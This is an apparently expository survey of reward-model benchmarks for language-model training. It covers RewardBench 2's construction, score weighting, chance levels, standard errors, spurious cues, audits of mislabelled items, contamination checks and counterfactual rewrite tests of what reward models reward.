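Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than its predecessor by adding rejected answers and collecting new prompts. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real users, whereas RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE reuse prompts from public tests, which developers also use to evaluate trained policies. The labeling method differs across RewardBench 2's six subsets.

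- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some of the wrong answers are natural mistakes, and others come from models instructed to make subtle errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had to agree on which answer was accurate, and about 30% of the items dropped out because they didn't.
- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt has an added constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks which answer obeys it. All four answers come from the same language model, so that their general quality is similar.
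- **Math (183).** The most common answer among many samples served as the provisional key, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety (450).** The chosen answer declines a request that the model should not fully comply with, and the three rejected ones comply. GPT-4o applied a set of written criteria and the researchers checked the results.
- **Focus (495).** A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the rejected answers respond to the altered versions. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, they discuss diplomacy, the environment and public opinion afterwards.
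- **Ties (102).** These prompts have several equally good answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow".

The Ties score measures whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model scores two right answers, "red" and "green", at 3.1 and 2.7, and a wrong answer at 2.5. The order is correct, but the gap is 0.2 and the spread is 0.4. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from the wrong answer to "green".

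### Which benchmark for which target

| Benchmark | Items | What decides the label | Chance level | Weights in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Mostly construction: strong against weak model, bugs, refusals | 50% | Four sections equally, older sets at half |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Planted errors, answer keys, unit tests, refusals | 50% | Four domains equally |
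| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists | GPT-4's scores | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists | Helpfulness and harmlessness, pairs and lists, all equally |
| PPE, human part | 16,038 pairs | Users' votes | 50% | One set |
| PPE, correctness part | 2,555 prompts | Checking programs | 50% on pairs | Five source tests equally |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers | Checking programs, language models, manual checks | 25% | Six subsets equally |

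A developer who wants to predict the choices of ordinary users should start with the human part of PPE. The held-out pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference are an alternative for predicting the judgement of annotators who follow written guidelines. A developer can also test for correctness with JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists narrower benchmarks for instruction following, images, retrieved documents and agents, and adds one for law.

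The choice of benchmark matters because, among reward models that someone might use, a high RewardBench 2 score is only a rough guide to agreement with human votes. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.89 with the human part of PPE. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on preference pairs with flipped labels. Those three scored between 6 and 42 on RewardBench 2, while the rest scored between 50 and 73. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.78 and 0.46.

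The most recent broad comparisons are from 2026. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, gave a language model acting as judge a written procedure and a store of checklists, criteria and tools to consult, and compared it with other systems:

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
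| Qwen3.5-27B as judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| The same, with extra material for each item | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because its extra material can include reference answers or the output of a checking program. The second row is a small open model with a scalar head, which is also the top model in Malik and colleagues' own results. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists PPE scores for a sister model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, of 70.6% on human votes and 75.1% on correctness. No other system in that paper's table scores above 68% on human votes.

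### One average, different models

Suppose one reward model scores 90% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, 75% on Normal and 60% on Hard, and another scores 75% on all three. Both average 75%. The first model's score drops 30 points when the richer style moves from the right answer to the wrong one, while the second model's score stays the same. A debiasing method that turned the first model into the second would remove a large bias, but a paper that reported only the average would show no change.

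The gains and losses largely cancel because the same bias helps on Easy comparisons and hurts on Hard ones. Here $d$ is the part of the score difference (chosen minus rejected) that comes from content, and $s$ is the bonus the model gives to the richer style. The model is right on a Normal comparison if $d > 0$, on an Easy one if $d + s > 0$ and on a Hard one if $d - s > 0$. If $d$ follows a bell curve across items and the model gets 75% of Normal comparisons right, a style bonus of half a standard deviation raises Easy accuracy to 88% and lowers Hard accuracy to 57%. The average of the three splits falls only from 75% to 73.3%, even though Easy and Hard accuracy are now 31 points apart.

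Which model is better in practice depends on the answers it has to compare. If all the answers share a style, both models are right 75% of the time. If the wrong answers tend to be longer and better formatted than the right ones, the first model's accuracy falls towards 60%.

Real models differ in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had the top two averages, 70.1% and 70.0%. Skywork scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, while URM scored 84.0% on Easy and 53.0% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that they scored as a DPO policy, averaged only 64.8% but scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. It was the only one of their top 20 models that did better when the wrong answer had the richer style, and its Hard accuracy was 13 points above the next best.

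The splits matter less as the average rises. The three accuracies sum to three times the average and none can exceed 100%, so an average of 92.8% means Hard accuracy is at least 78.4%. With an average of 70.1%, Hard accuracy could in principle be as low as 10.3%.

An average over subsets can hide differences in skill as well as in bias. On RMB, Starling-RM-34B scores 71.2% overall and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 70.6%, but on the best-of-N lists Claude leads by 10 points on helpfulness and trails by almost 16 on harmlessness. Across all 19 models on the RMB leaderboard, though, models that judge helpfulness well also tend to judge harmlessness well, with a rank correlation of about +0.67. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the two goals conflict because they found a correlation of −0.57 between the ten best reward models' rankings on each. That correlation is misleading, because a model that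 is weak on one goal only gets into the top ten by being strong on the other.

Even a subset score may not carry over to another test of the same skill. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest accuracy on precise instruction following in Malik and colleagues' table, at 66.3%. On IF-RewardBench, which also tests instruction following, Chen and colleagues report an average Kendall correlation of 0.133 between the model's ranking of the answers and the correct one. Ignoring ties, this means it orders about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose correlation is 0.513. Someone who needs a reward model for complicated instructions would be badly served by choosing the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

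### What the weights do

The RewardBench 2 average weights its six subsets equally, whatever their size, so the 102 Ties items together count as much as the 495 Focus items. Getting one more Focus item right raises the average by 0.034 points, while getting one more Ties item right raises it by 0.163 points, nearly five times as much.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. With the six subsets weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.4. If every item counted equally, Gemini would average 80.4 and Skywork 84.5, because Gemini is ahead on the three small subsets (Math, Ties and precise instruction following) and Skywork on the three large ones, with a gap of 16 points on Focus. Neither set of weights is correct in general. Weighting subsets equally treats the six skills as equally important, while weighting items equally favors skills whose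 prompts were easy to collect. A developer who knows what the reward model is for can do better by choosing weights to suit that use. For a mathematics tutor, that might mean giving half the weight to Math and leaving out Ties. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert similarly recommends judging models on the dimensions that matter to the user.

Some benchmarks weight each score in their average by its number of items. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test on long research reports, has five scores. One is for pairs of reports. Groups of three and groups of four each have two scores, one for picking the best report and one for putting all the reports in order. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted average of 78.9, but the plain average of its five scores is 71.2. The gap comes mostly from ordering four reports, a task that has few items and that the model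 gets right 31% of the time.

It also helps to check that the numbers in a column are averages of the same thing. Wang, He and colleagues compare their reward model, DRM, with ArmoRM on six scores and report the largest gain on RMB, 78.0 against 64.6. The column is labeled as accuracy on pairs. But 64.6 is ArmoRM's overall score on Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard, and that score also counts the harder best-of-N lists. ArmoRM's accuracy on pairs there is 72.5. The entries for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are overall scores too. DRM's results elsewhere in the paper give it an overall score of about 70.4. With that figure, its lead over ArmoRM in the six-score average shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.6, and it drops from just above a rival model, URM, to just below it.

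### Chance levels

Random guessing gets 50% on items with two answers but only 25% on items with four, because each answer is equally likely to get the top score. A reward model with 50% accuracy is therefore no better than guessing on pairs, but twice as accurate as guessing on four-answer items. Chance is lower still on the Ties subset, because several right answers must all score higher than every wrong one.

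The number of answers also affects the accuracy of models that are far above chance. With three rejected answers, a model loses the item if it scores any one of them above the chosen answer. The three comparisons share the chosen answer, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and accuracy is higher than the pairwise accuracy cubed. Random scores, for example, get 25% rather than 12.5%. A rough conversion assumes that the scores of chosen and rejected answers follow bell curves of equal width. A model that is right on 75% of pairs then gets about 54% of four-answer items, and one that is right on 95% of pairs gets about 88%.

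Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. By this conversion, a model at 95% on the original would lose about seven of those points just from choosing among four answers instead of two, even if the items were no harder. Averaging RewardBench 2 with pairwise benchmarks has the same problem, because a one-point gain doesn't represent the same improvement on each.

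Scores well below chance are also informative. One of the models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. It had learned a good deal about which answers are better but ranked them in reverse.

### Sampling error

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of all the prompts that its builders could have used. A different sample would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much they would typically vary. For a subset with $n_k$ items and accuracy $p_k$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)/n_k}$. For the average of six equally weighted subsets it is

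$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

The table applies this to the top two models in Malik and colleagues' results, treating the Ties score as if it were a plain accuracy. The second model, LMUnit, is a language model that Contextual AI trained as a judge.

| Subset | Items | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Its standard error | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
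| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 54.4 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 72.7 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 96.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 | 90.1 |
| **Average** | 1,865 | **84.1** | **1.1** | **82.1** |

The top model's average has a standard error of 1.08 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 82.0 to 86.3. Three small subsets (Ties, Math and precise instruction following) contain 24% of the items but contribute 91% of the variance, because weighting subsets equally gives each item in a small subset more influence. Adding 500 Focus items would barely make the average more precise.

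LMUnit has a standard error of 1.05 points. If its error and Skywork's were independent, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Skywork's two-point lead would be 1.4 times that. Two equally good models would be at least this far apart about one time in six. The lead also depends heavily on one subset, precise instruction following, where Skywork's advantage of 19 items out of 160 adds 2.0 points to its average. Compared with the standard errors, Skill-RM's lead of 0.9 points over Skywork on RewardBench 2 is too small to be evidence of a difference. The same is true of its lead of 1.3 points over the plain Qwen judge on JudgeBench, where 620 pairs give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points.

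Leaderboards also tend to overstate the top model's accuracy, because its score usually reflects luck as well as ability. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models. When many models have similar true accuracy, the one with the highest score probably did better on the benchmark's prompts than it would on new ones.

A benchmark with many comparisons can seem more precise than it is. RM-Bench has 11,943 comparisons, nine for each of 1,327 prompts. A model that misses the error in one version of an answer will often miss it in the others, so treating the comparisons as independent can understate the standard error by up to a factor of three. PPE has the same problem because it uses five pairs per question.

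Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate standard errors suggest. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. In a subset of $n$ items, the lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Skywork led LMUnit by 19 items, or 11.9 points, on precise instruction following. If there were 30 items that only Skywork got right and 11 that only LMUnit got right, the standard error of the lead would be 3.9 points, and the lead would be strong evidence that Skywork is better at this task. If the numbers were 55 and 36, the standard error would be 5.9 points and the evidence much weaker. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so this comparison needs the results for each item. A public Stanford database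 has such results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark.

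## Checking the test set for giveaway cues and wrong labels

A standard error reflects only the uncertainty from sampling a benchmark's prompts. Adding more items doesn't remove faults in the items themselves. A reward model can get an item right by using a feature unrelated to quality, or be marked wrong because the label is wrong. The item may also have been in its training data. An evaluator can check for all three problems, often using published results.

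### How far length alone goes

A cue-only baseline is a rule that predicts the label from a superficial feature and ignores the content of the answers. A reward model must score higher than this baseline for its score to be evidence that it has learned more than the cue.

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, counted how often the chosen answer in RewardBench is the longer one. They noticed the length imbalance while testing FLAMe, a family of judge models they trained on 5.3 million human judgements. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts and exclude pairs of equal length.

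| Category | Longer answer chosen | Better rule | Accuracy of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | Pick the longer | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | Pick the shorter | 70.4% |
| Math | 6.5% | Pick the shorter | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | Pick the shorter | 64.3% |
| Safety | 41.9% | Pick the shorter | 58.1% |

A program that uses only the category and the lengths of the two answers would average 73.1% over the five categories. RewardBench combines mathematics and coding into one section, which lowers the program's average to 71.6%. On the same four sections, Vu and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo at 64.5%, Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 76.0% and GPT-4o at 84.7%. In Chat Hard, picking the shorter answer scores the same as GPT-4o and ten points higher than Claude 3 Opus.

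The program needs the category, because picking the shorter answer in every category would average only 57%. But a reward model gets the prompt as input and can easily distinguish a mathematics problem from a request for a recipe. Whether it learns to treat length differently in each depends on its training data. FLAMe's training data included pairs made from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions. Each pair set a human solution against a wrong one from a language model. RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from the same collection and are constructed the same way, so a model trained on such data may well encounter the same length difference in training and in the test.

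The mathematics pairs contain an even simpler giveaway. Wang and colleagues point out that the chosen answers put the result in a box, using the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". If this holds throughout, a one-line program that looks for the box gets every pair right. Vu and colleagues also found that words such as "I", "can", "need" and "find" occur mostly in the rejected solutions, and that "sorry" is nearly 23% more frequent in the chosen answers in Safety. The GPT-4 labels in Chat Hard also give an advantage to models that tend to favor the same answers as GPT-4.

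A high baseline does not prove that a particular reward model takes the shortcut, but the model's accuracy on pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer gives more evidence. In about 75 of the 358 Chat pairs, the chosen answer is the shorter one. If a reward model gets 95% of all Chat pairs right but only 80% of those 75, it must be right on about 99% of the others, so its score depends heavily on length or on something correlated with length. Anyone who has the results for each item can do this calculation in a few minutes.

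### Searching for unknown cues

Researchers can check for cues such as length and boxes only after someone has thought of them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a way to search for cues that nobody has thought of. They developed it for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and then applied the first half of it to RewardBench 2.

GPT-4o first reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern, such as "more than three bullet points", as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples and sends faulty lines back for repair. The program then removes near-duplicates, runs every remaining line on all the data, and tests whether each pattern correlates with a label.

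Testing hundreds of patterns would produce some that look significant by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore correct for multiple testing and require each pattern to pass again on the 30% of the data they set aside. A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5. This ratio is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, if 50% of answers with some phrase are chosen (odds of 1) and 20% of answers without it are chosen (odds of 0.25), the odds ratio is 4.

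These are some of the patterns that passed:

| Subset | Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share of answers with the cue that have that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | "Sorry" or "apologies" | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
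| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

None of the 95 candidate cues passed the test on the precise instruction following subset. All four answers to each prompt in this subset come from the same language model, which may have removed most differences in style. The subset also has only 160 prompts, so the test could have missed weak cues.

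In their main text, Ravuru and Srivastava report the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but their full list gives that figure for the narrower cue in the table and 25.5 for apologetic language. The 161 probably rests on very few answers. The plain odds ratio is infinite when a cue never occurs in a rejected answer, so a finite figure implies a correction. If each answer counted as one case, the data set aside for Safety held about 540 answers, 135 of them chosen. The usual correction, which adds a half to each of the four counts, then gives 161 for a cue that occurs in about 22 answers. The plain formula gives roughly 25.5 for a cue that occurs in nine answers, eight of them chosen. Neither cue could account for much of a model's Safety score by itself.

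The Focus cues are weaker but affect far more items. Answers longer than 300 words are rejected 82% of the time, compared with 75% for all answers. The odds ratio implies that answers of up to 300 words are chosen about 58% of the time, compared with 18% for longer ones. Ravuru and Srivastava connect this with the known tendency of reward models to favour long, heavily formatted answers, but on Focus that tendency lowers a model's score, while favouring short answers raises it. A debiasing method that simply penalised length could therefore raise the Focus score without improving the model's judgement of whether an answer is on topic.

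### Cues that models ignore and cues that belong to the answer

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these cues. Their experiments on classifiers show that models trained on the same data can differ in whether they use a cue. They trained two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One cue for contradiction was a common verb such as "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second, with an odds ratio of 5.39. When they reworded examples to remove this cue but keep the meaning, BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by about 7 percentage points, while RoBERTa's hardly changed.

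It is less clear whether the models relied on the strongest cue in that data, which has an odds ratio of 10. Neither model showed a reliance on it in the test, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong cue in the data can go unused. But only 27 reworded examples were available, and the average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for cues that the models were found to rely on. The authors estimate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

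Other cues predict the label because they are part of what makes the answer right. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "superb" had odds ratios of about 5 for a positive label. Removing such sentiment words while keeping the review's verdict changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that reviewers use these words to express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect, so nobody should want to remove their influence. One of the cues they found in Ties is the name of a Harry Potter house. They call it annotation noise, but more likely a prompt asks for one of the houses and the names are the correct answers. The cue could pass both rounds of testing if answers to the same prompt landed in both parts of the data, which is a reason to split the data by prompt when repeating the search.

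Refusal phrases are a partly spurious cue. The chosen answer in RewardBench 2's Safety subset often declines the request, so many correct answers there include a phrase like "I can't help with that", but the apology that often comes with it is unnecessary. A reward model could gain points on this subset by favouring anything that sounds like a refusal, and then fail on harmless prompts. An experiment on the model itself is needed to tell whether it responds to the refusal or to the apology.

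UNMASK also misses giveaways that a line of code cannot detect, such as a confident tone or a particular choice of topics, so a benchmark that passes the search may still contain them.

### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Sometimes a reward model is marked wrong on an item because the label is wrong. Checking thousands of labels by hand is too expensive, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which better models do worse. They used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together, with language models in place of the pupils.

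They ran 114 models, including six reward models, on RewardBench, most of RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The chance that a model agrees with the official label on an item follows a curve with four parameters:

$$P(\text{agree}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steep the curve is around that difficulty. The parameters $c$ and $d$ are the rates at which very weak and very strong models agree with the label. On a correctly labelled pair, $c$ is usually near 0.5 and $d$ near 1. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a model of ability −2 then agrees 51% of the time and a model of ability 2 agrees 99% of the time. If the label is wrong, $d$ is near 0, so the weak model still agrees 49% of the time but the strong one agrees only 1% of the time.

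The best models still tend to get a hard item right when its label is correct. The ceiling $d$ therefore distinguishes wrong labels from difficult questions better than the item's average score does.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success went with success elsewhere in the same subset. With the abilities fixed, they fitted a separate curve to each of 19,164 items. Simply reading off $d$ turned out to be unreliable, since the fitting procedure could settle on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73. So they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the two fits:

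$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive value means that the answers fit a wrong label better than a right one. At $\Delta\ell = 0.05$, the 114 answers together are $e^{0.05 \times 114}$, or about 300, times as probable under a ceiling of 0 as under a ceiling of 1. That figure treats the models as independent, which overstates the evidence because many of them share training data.

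The test flagged 874 items, and 81% of them had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those without a clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the label, did almost as well, at 91.5%. An evaluator without time to fit curves can therefore start with the items where a group of strong models gives a different answer from the label.

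These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which supplied the reference labels. For each item, it received up to three justifications for the official answer and up to three for the main alternative, then gave a verdict. GPT-5.4 isn't an independent standard, because the audit looks for items where strong models disagree with the label, and a strong model then decides which is right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but if most strong models share a mistake, the audit would still count it as an error in the benchmark. Land and Bikel also reviewed by hand every item with $\Delta\ell$ above 0.05, except those in a set of expert-written science questions. They found that GPT-5.4's verdict sometimes favoured the official answer when neither answer was clearly better.

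The science questions provide a partial check on the audit, since two outside experts had to answer each one correctly before it entered the test. The audit flagged 6 of the 165, and only one was among the top 200. On some hard questions, weak models score near chance while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same curve as a wrong label. A flag is therefore a reason to read the item but isn't enough to justify reversing its label.

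### Where the errors are

The share of flagged items varies a lot between subsets. Land and Bikel calculate it after removing items on which all the generative models gave the same answer and items with no clear majority answer.

| Benchmark | Subset | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 13% |
| | Chat Hard | 10% |
| | Safety | 4% |
| | Reasoning | Under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 21% |
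| | Focus | 10% |
| | Factuality | 10% |
| | Math | 9% |
| | Safety | 7% |
| RM-Bench | Chat, Easy | 15% |
| | Chat, Normal | 13% |
| | Chat, Hard | 32% |

Many errors come from rules that label answers mechanically, such as preferring whichever answer GPT-4 rated higher. In one pair from RewardBench's Chat Hard section, the preferred answer wrongly claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan, while the rejected answer is shorter and doesn't make this mistake. Of the 45 audited pairs labelled this way, 18% were flagged, compared with 4 to 7% in the rest of Chat Hard.

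Other errors carry over from one benchmark to the next. A JudgeBench question asks how far a falling object travels along a curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but an earlier test that turned the problem into a multiple-choice question listed 198.7 as the correct answer. JudgeBench reused that answer key, and both answers in its pair are wrong.

The 32% flag rate for RM-Bench affects how to read its Hard accuracy. The chosen answers in this subset are short summaries, and shortening sometimes removed what the user had asked for. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen answer is a single sentence restating the task, while the rejected one contains a working program. A reward model that prefers the program is marked wrong. If about four in five of the flagged labels are wrong or doubtful, as in the audit overall, then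 for a quarter of this subset, preferring the rejected answer could reflect either a bias towards detail or good judgement. A debiasing method that makes a model favour short answers would raise its score on those items without improving its judgement.

A small check of 50 hard RewardBench items seems to contradict the audit, since it disagreed with only one official label (98% agreement), but the two results can both be true. The 95% figure applies only to the 200 most suspicious items out of more than 19,000. Of the 2,652 RewardBench items audited, the audit flagged 86, about 3%, so a random 50 would contain one or two of them. If all 50 came from Chat Hard, where the rate is higher, we would expect about four bad labels, but about one sample in ten would still have at most one. A single error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from nearly zero to 10.6%. The two checks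 may also have treated unclear items differently, because a reader can accept an official answer as reasonable while finding the other one just as good.

### Models that agree with the wrong labels

A model that judges answers on their merits should usually disagree with wrong labels, so unusually high agreement with them suggests that the model learned the labels, or the rule that produced them, in some other way.

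Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest in Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is accidental contamination, since the model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs drawn from public data, which may include benchmark items or their sources. The other is over-optimisation, in which developers generate training data or select models with public benchmarks in mind. The developers have not released the training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap directly.

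A third possibility is that the model ranks answers by the same rule the benchmark's builders used, without having seen the benchmark's items. About three-quarters of the preference items above the 0.05 threshold come from RM-Bench. A model that always ranks a bland but accurate summary above a useful answer with a small error would match many of those labels.

On average, about 5% of items in each audited subset of RewardBench 2 exceed the 0.05 threshold. If the 40-point gap held there too, it would add about two points to the model's average across those subsets, roughly equal to its leaderboard lead over second place. The precise instruction following subset has the highest share of flagged items. The model did best there relative to its rivals but poorly on a separate test of the same skill, which is consistent with all three explanations.

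### Overlap between training and test data

Checking for overlap is easier when the training data are public. Skywork's earlier preference set, from October 2024, combined several existing collections, including HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard. Skywork later released a second version that left out about 5,000 Magpie pairs because their prompts shared many word sequences with RewardBench prompts. Anyone comparing RewardBench scores therefore needs to know which version each reward model was trained on, whether it came from Skywork or from another developer who reused the data.

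The usual check for overlap between training and test prompts looks for sequences of several words that occur in both. It finds copies and light edits but misses paraphrases and translations. Prompts from a shared source are a good place to look first. Wang and colleagues took the general and scientific prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from WildChat, which also supplied most of the prompts in RMB, so a developer who trains on one of these datasets and tests on the other should search for duplicates. The evaluator can then leave out any duplicates and recalculate the accuracy. A shared prompt is less serious if the answers differ, but the model may still have learned what a good answer to that prompt contains.

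Developers can fit a model to a benchmark by using its scores to make decisions, even if the training data and the benchmark share no prompts. Vu and colleagues report doing this. RewardBench has no separate development set, so they fine-tuned a model briefly on each of their training tasks, measured the effect on each RewardBench category and gave more weight to the tasks that helped. The resulting model was trained on about a twenty-fifth as many examples as the standard version of FLAMe and scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 86.0% for the standard version. Vu and colleagues conclude from its results on other tests that they did not overfit. But it averaged 60.8% on the other eleven benchmarks in their comparison, against 63.9% for the standard version, and did worse on seven of them. The shorter training may account for part of that loss.

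## Changing one feature at a time to see what the model rewards

Searching a test set for giveaway cues shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether a particular reward model uses them. An evaluator can test this by changing the cue in an answer, keeping everything else the same as far as possible, and checking whether the score changes. The original and edited answers form a counterfactual pair.

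### How the test works

Comparing answers that happen to have a feature with answers that don't can give the wrong result. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data set in which negative answers also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will give the negative answers a lower average score, and an evaluator who compares the averages will wrongly conclude that the model rewards positive sentiment.

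The evaluator needs what statisticians call an average treatment effect. Write $y(1)$ for an answer with the feature and $y(0)$ for the same answer without it. The effect of the feature on the score $R$ is then

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\right].$$

To estimate how a feature affects a reward model's scores, the evaluator edits a set of answers to add or remove that feature, usually by giving a language model an instruction such as "make this answer longer but change nothing else". To check the edits, people should read a sample of pairs without knowing which version was edited, and judge whether the versions differ in that feature and whether one is better. The reward model then scores both versions under the same prompt, and the evaluator records the average difference and how often the edited version scores higher.

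Small tests detect only strong preferences. A reward model with no preference for the feature could still score the edited version higher in 40 to 60 of 100 pairs by chance.

Reading the edits matters because language models can misunderstand the task. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered a question instead of rewording it as they had asked. When they asked it to add negative sentiment to text that had no sentiment, it produced a question about folding clothes so that they are "annoyingly the same size". A score difference between the original and that edit would not show how the reward model treats sentiment.

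### When the rewrite changes something else

The main objection to these tests is that a rewrite nearly always changes more than the target feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates added length with an answer about the benefits of exercise. The short version lists heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. If a reward model scores the long version higher, the reason could be the extra information.

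Reber and colleagues' answer is to rewrite twice. They demonstrate it on film reviews, with a feature that should not matter at all: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. These are the scores that the reward model FsfairX gave to one review:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
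|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see...") | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see...") | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see...") | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is right because rewriting fixed the typos in both, and they differ only in how they begin.

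In general, suppose the answer without the feature would score $q$, the feature adds $e$, and the rewriter's polishing adds $p$. The original has the feature but no polish, so it scores $q + e$. The first rewrite scores $q + p$ and the second scores $q + e + p$. The original minus the first rewrite is $e - p$, which combines the effects of the feature and the polish. The second rewrite minus the first is $e$. In the film review, $e$ is 0 and $p$ is 2.0.

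This works only if the polishing is the same on average whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and if its effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. Both conditions seem to hold in the vowel experiment. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages became increasingly negative. They got a similar result when they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero even when they selected the reviews so that all the long ones were positive.

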